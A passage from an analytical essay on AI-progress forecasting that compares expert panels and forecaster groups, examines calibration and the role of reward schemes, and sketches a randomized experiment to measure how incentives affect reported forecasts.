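Different definitions explain only part of the gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would meet most of LEAP's definition, except perhaps the limit on cost. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give such AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, but LEAP's experts gave their milestone an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. Even if the panel took several years to agree that AGI had arrived, the two groups could hardly both be well calibrated.

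Some of this disagreement may come from when the forecasts were made. LEAP's experts answered before METR's report on Anthropic and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The AI Futures Project's predicted dates have moved a long way in a few months. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a lab's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he still gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human researchers before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi, who follows the same evidence, puts the chance of it happening in 2027 at under 50%.

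These revisions allow a partial test of calibration before any of the milestones arrive. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 30% chance today, the probabilities she might give next year, weighted by how likely each is, must also average 30%. Otherwise she already expects to change her mind in a particular direction and should do so now. One large change doesn't prove that she is miscalibrated, but repeated changes in the same direction suggest that she reacts too slowly to evidence.

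When LEAP repeated its question on AI's impact by 2040, the panel's average answer rose over nine months, but many members did not raise theirs. The question uses a scale on which level 8 is the most important technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is the most important of a millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Across the two groups combined, 15% raised their answer by more than a whole level and 11% lowered it by that much.

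Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have moved much further. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Sarma and colleagues note that describing the same milestone differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. A change in rewards would need a very large effect to be noticeable among shifts of this size.

### How much of this is due to incentives

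Forecasters working for cash prizes underestimated performance on the MATH benchmark in 2022, participants in a tournament that also rewarded persuasion underestimated the Olympiad result, and a panel with fees and accuracy prizes probably underestimated the time horizon. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had no formal reward and already expected fast progress, but in their August forecast they still underestimated how much AI was speeding up research. They also argue for a pause in AI development, and if they had been exaggerating to support that argument, the forecast should have been too high.

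The errors went in the same direction under very different rewards, so the rewards were likely not the main cause. The forecasters probably shared a view of how quickly AI could improve. A proper scoring rule would encourage them to report that view honestly, but they would still score badly because the view was wrong.

But a run of underestimates could also come from a single surprise. Suppose AI progress each year is either fast or slow, with equal chances, and that 90% of benchmark questions resolve Yes in a fast year and 10% in a slow one. A forecaster who can't tell which kind of year is coming should say 50% on every question. If she answers 20 questions and the year is fast, about 18 will resolve Yes, and she will appear to have badly underestimated AI progress. Over many years, though, about half of her questions would resolve Yes, as she forecast.

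Correlation between questions limits how much a track record can show, just as it limits the effect of adding questions to a Metaculus tournament. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.5, the four AI results in the 2022 tournament count as about 1.6 independent ones, and 20 results would count as only 1.9. Adding benchmarks therefore barely helps, and track records need to cover more years than the roughly five covered here.

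The designs also differ in ways unrelated to rewards. Hypermind's contestants forecast before ChatGPT existed, while LEAP's panel forecast after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Real-money markets mostly list questions about releases and rankings. These resolve quickly, and forecasting them well depends partly on leaks. A market with a better Brier score than a panel may therefore have had better forecasters, easier questions or shorter deadlines. The 2022 tournament avoided some of these problems by holding the questions and dates fixed, but it compared two kinds of forecaster rather than different rewards.

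### What a fair test would need

To measure how rewards affect forecasts, an organiser would have to recruit one pool of forecasters and assign them to rewards at random. One group could receive a flat fee, another $100 × (1 − Brier score) for each question, and a third prizes for the top ranks on a public leaderboard. A fourth could trade with real money. All groups should answer the same questions on the same days, with the same background information. The average payment should also be equal across groups, because otherwise a difference in their results might only reflect extra effort by the better-paid forecasters.

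The groups would also have to forecast without copying each other, which is hard to ensure when anyone can look up a price on Kalshi or ask an AI system for a forecast. The organiser should decide in advance how to combine each group's forecasts and how to treat people who leave. If weak forecasters drop out of the contest group but stay in the flat-fee group, the contest will seem to improve accuracy even if it changes nobody's forecast.

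Accuracy would be the hardest thing to measure. In the earlier example, one group says 60% and another says 70% about events that have a 70% chance, and the second group's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average. If the questions' outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the average difference over one year's questions has a random error of at least 0.04, however many questions the organiser asks. Reducing that error to 0.005, half the expected difference, would take almost 70 independent years. Adding questions from unrelated fields would reduce the error, but the experiment would no longer be only about AI.

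The effect of a reward on what people report is much easier to measure, because the organiser doesn't have to wait for outcomes. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points among their forecasts, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of two points. If prizes for rank raise the average forecast on a benchmark question from 70% to 76%, a single survey could probably detect it. Exaggeration in both directions would cancel out in the average, so the organiser would also need to compare the spread of forecasts in each group.

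A difference between the groups wouldn't show which was more honest, because people who work harder may also change their beliefs. To find out, the organiser could give the same people some questions with known odds, as Danz and colleagues did in the laboratory, and check whether each reward leads them to report those odds correctly. The AI questions would still need to resolve before anyone knew whether more honest forecasts were also better calibrated.
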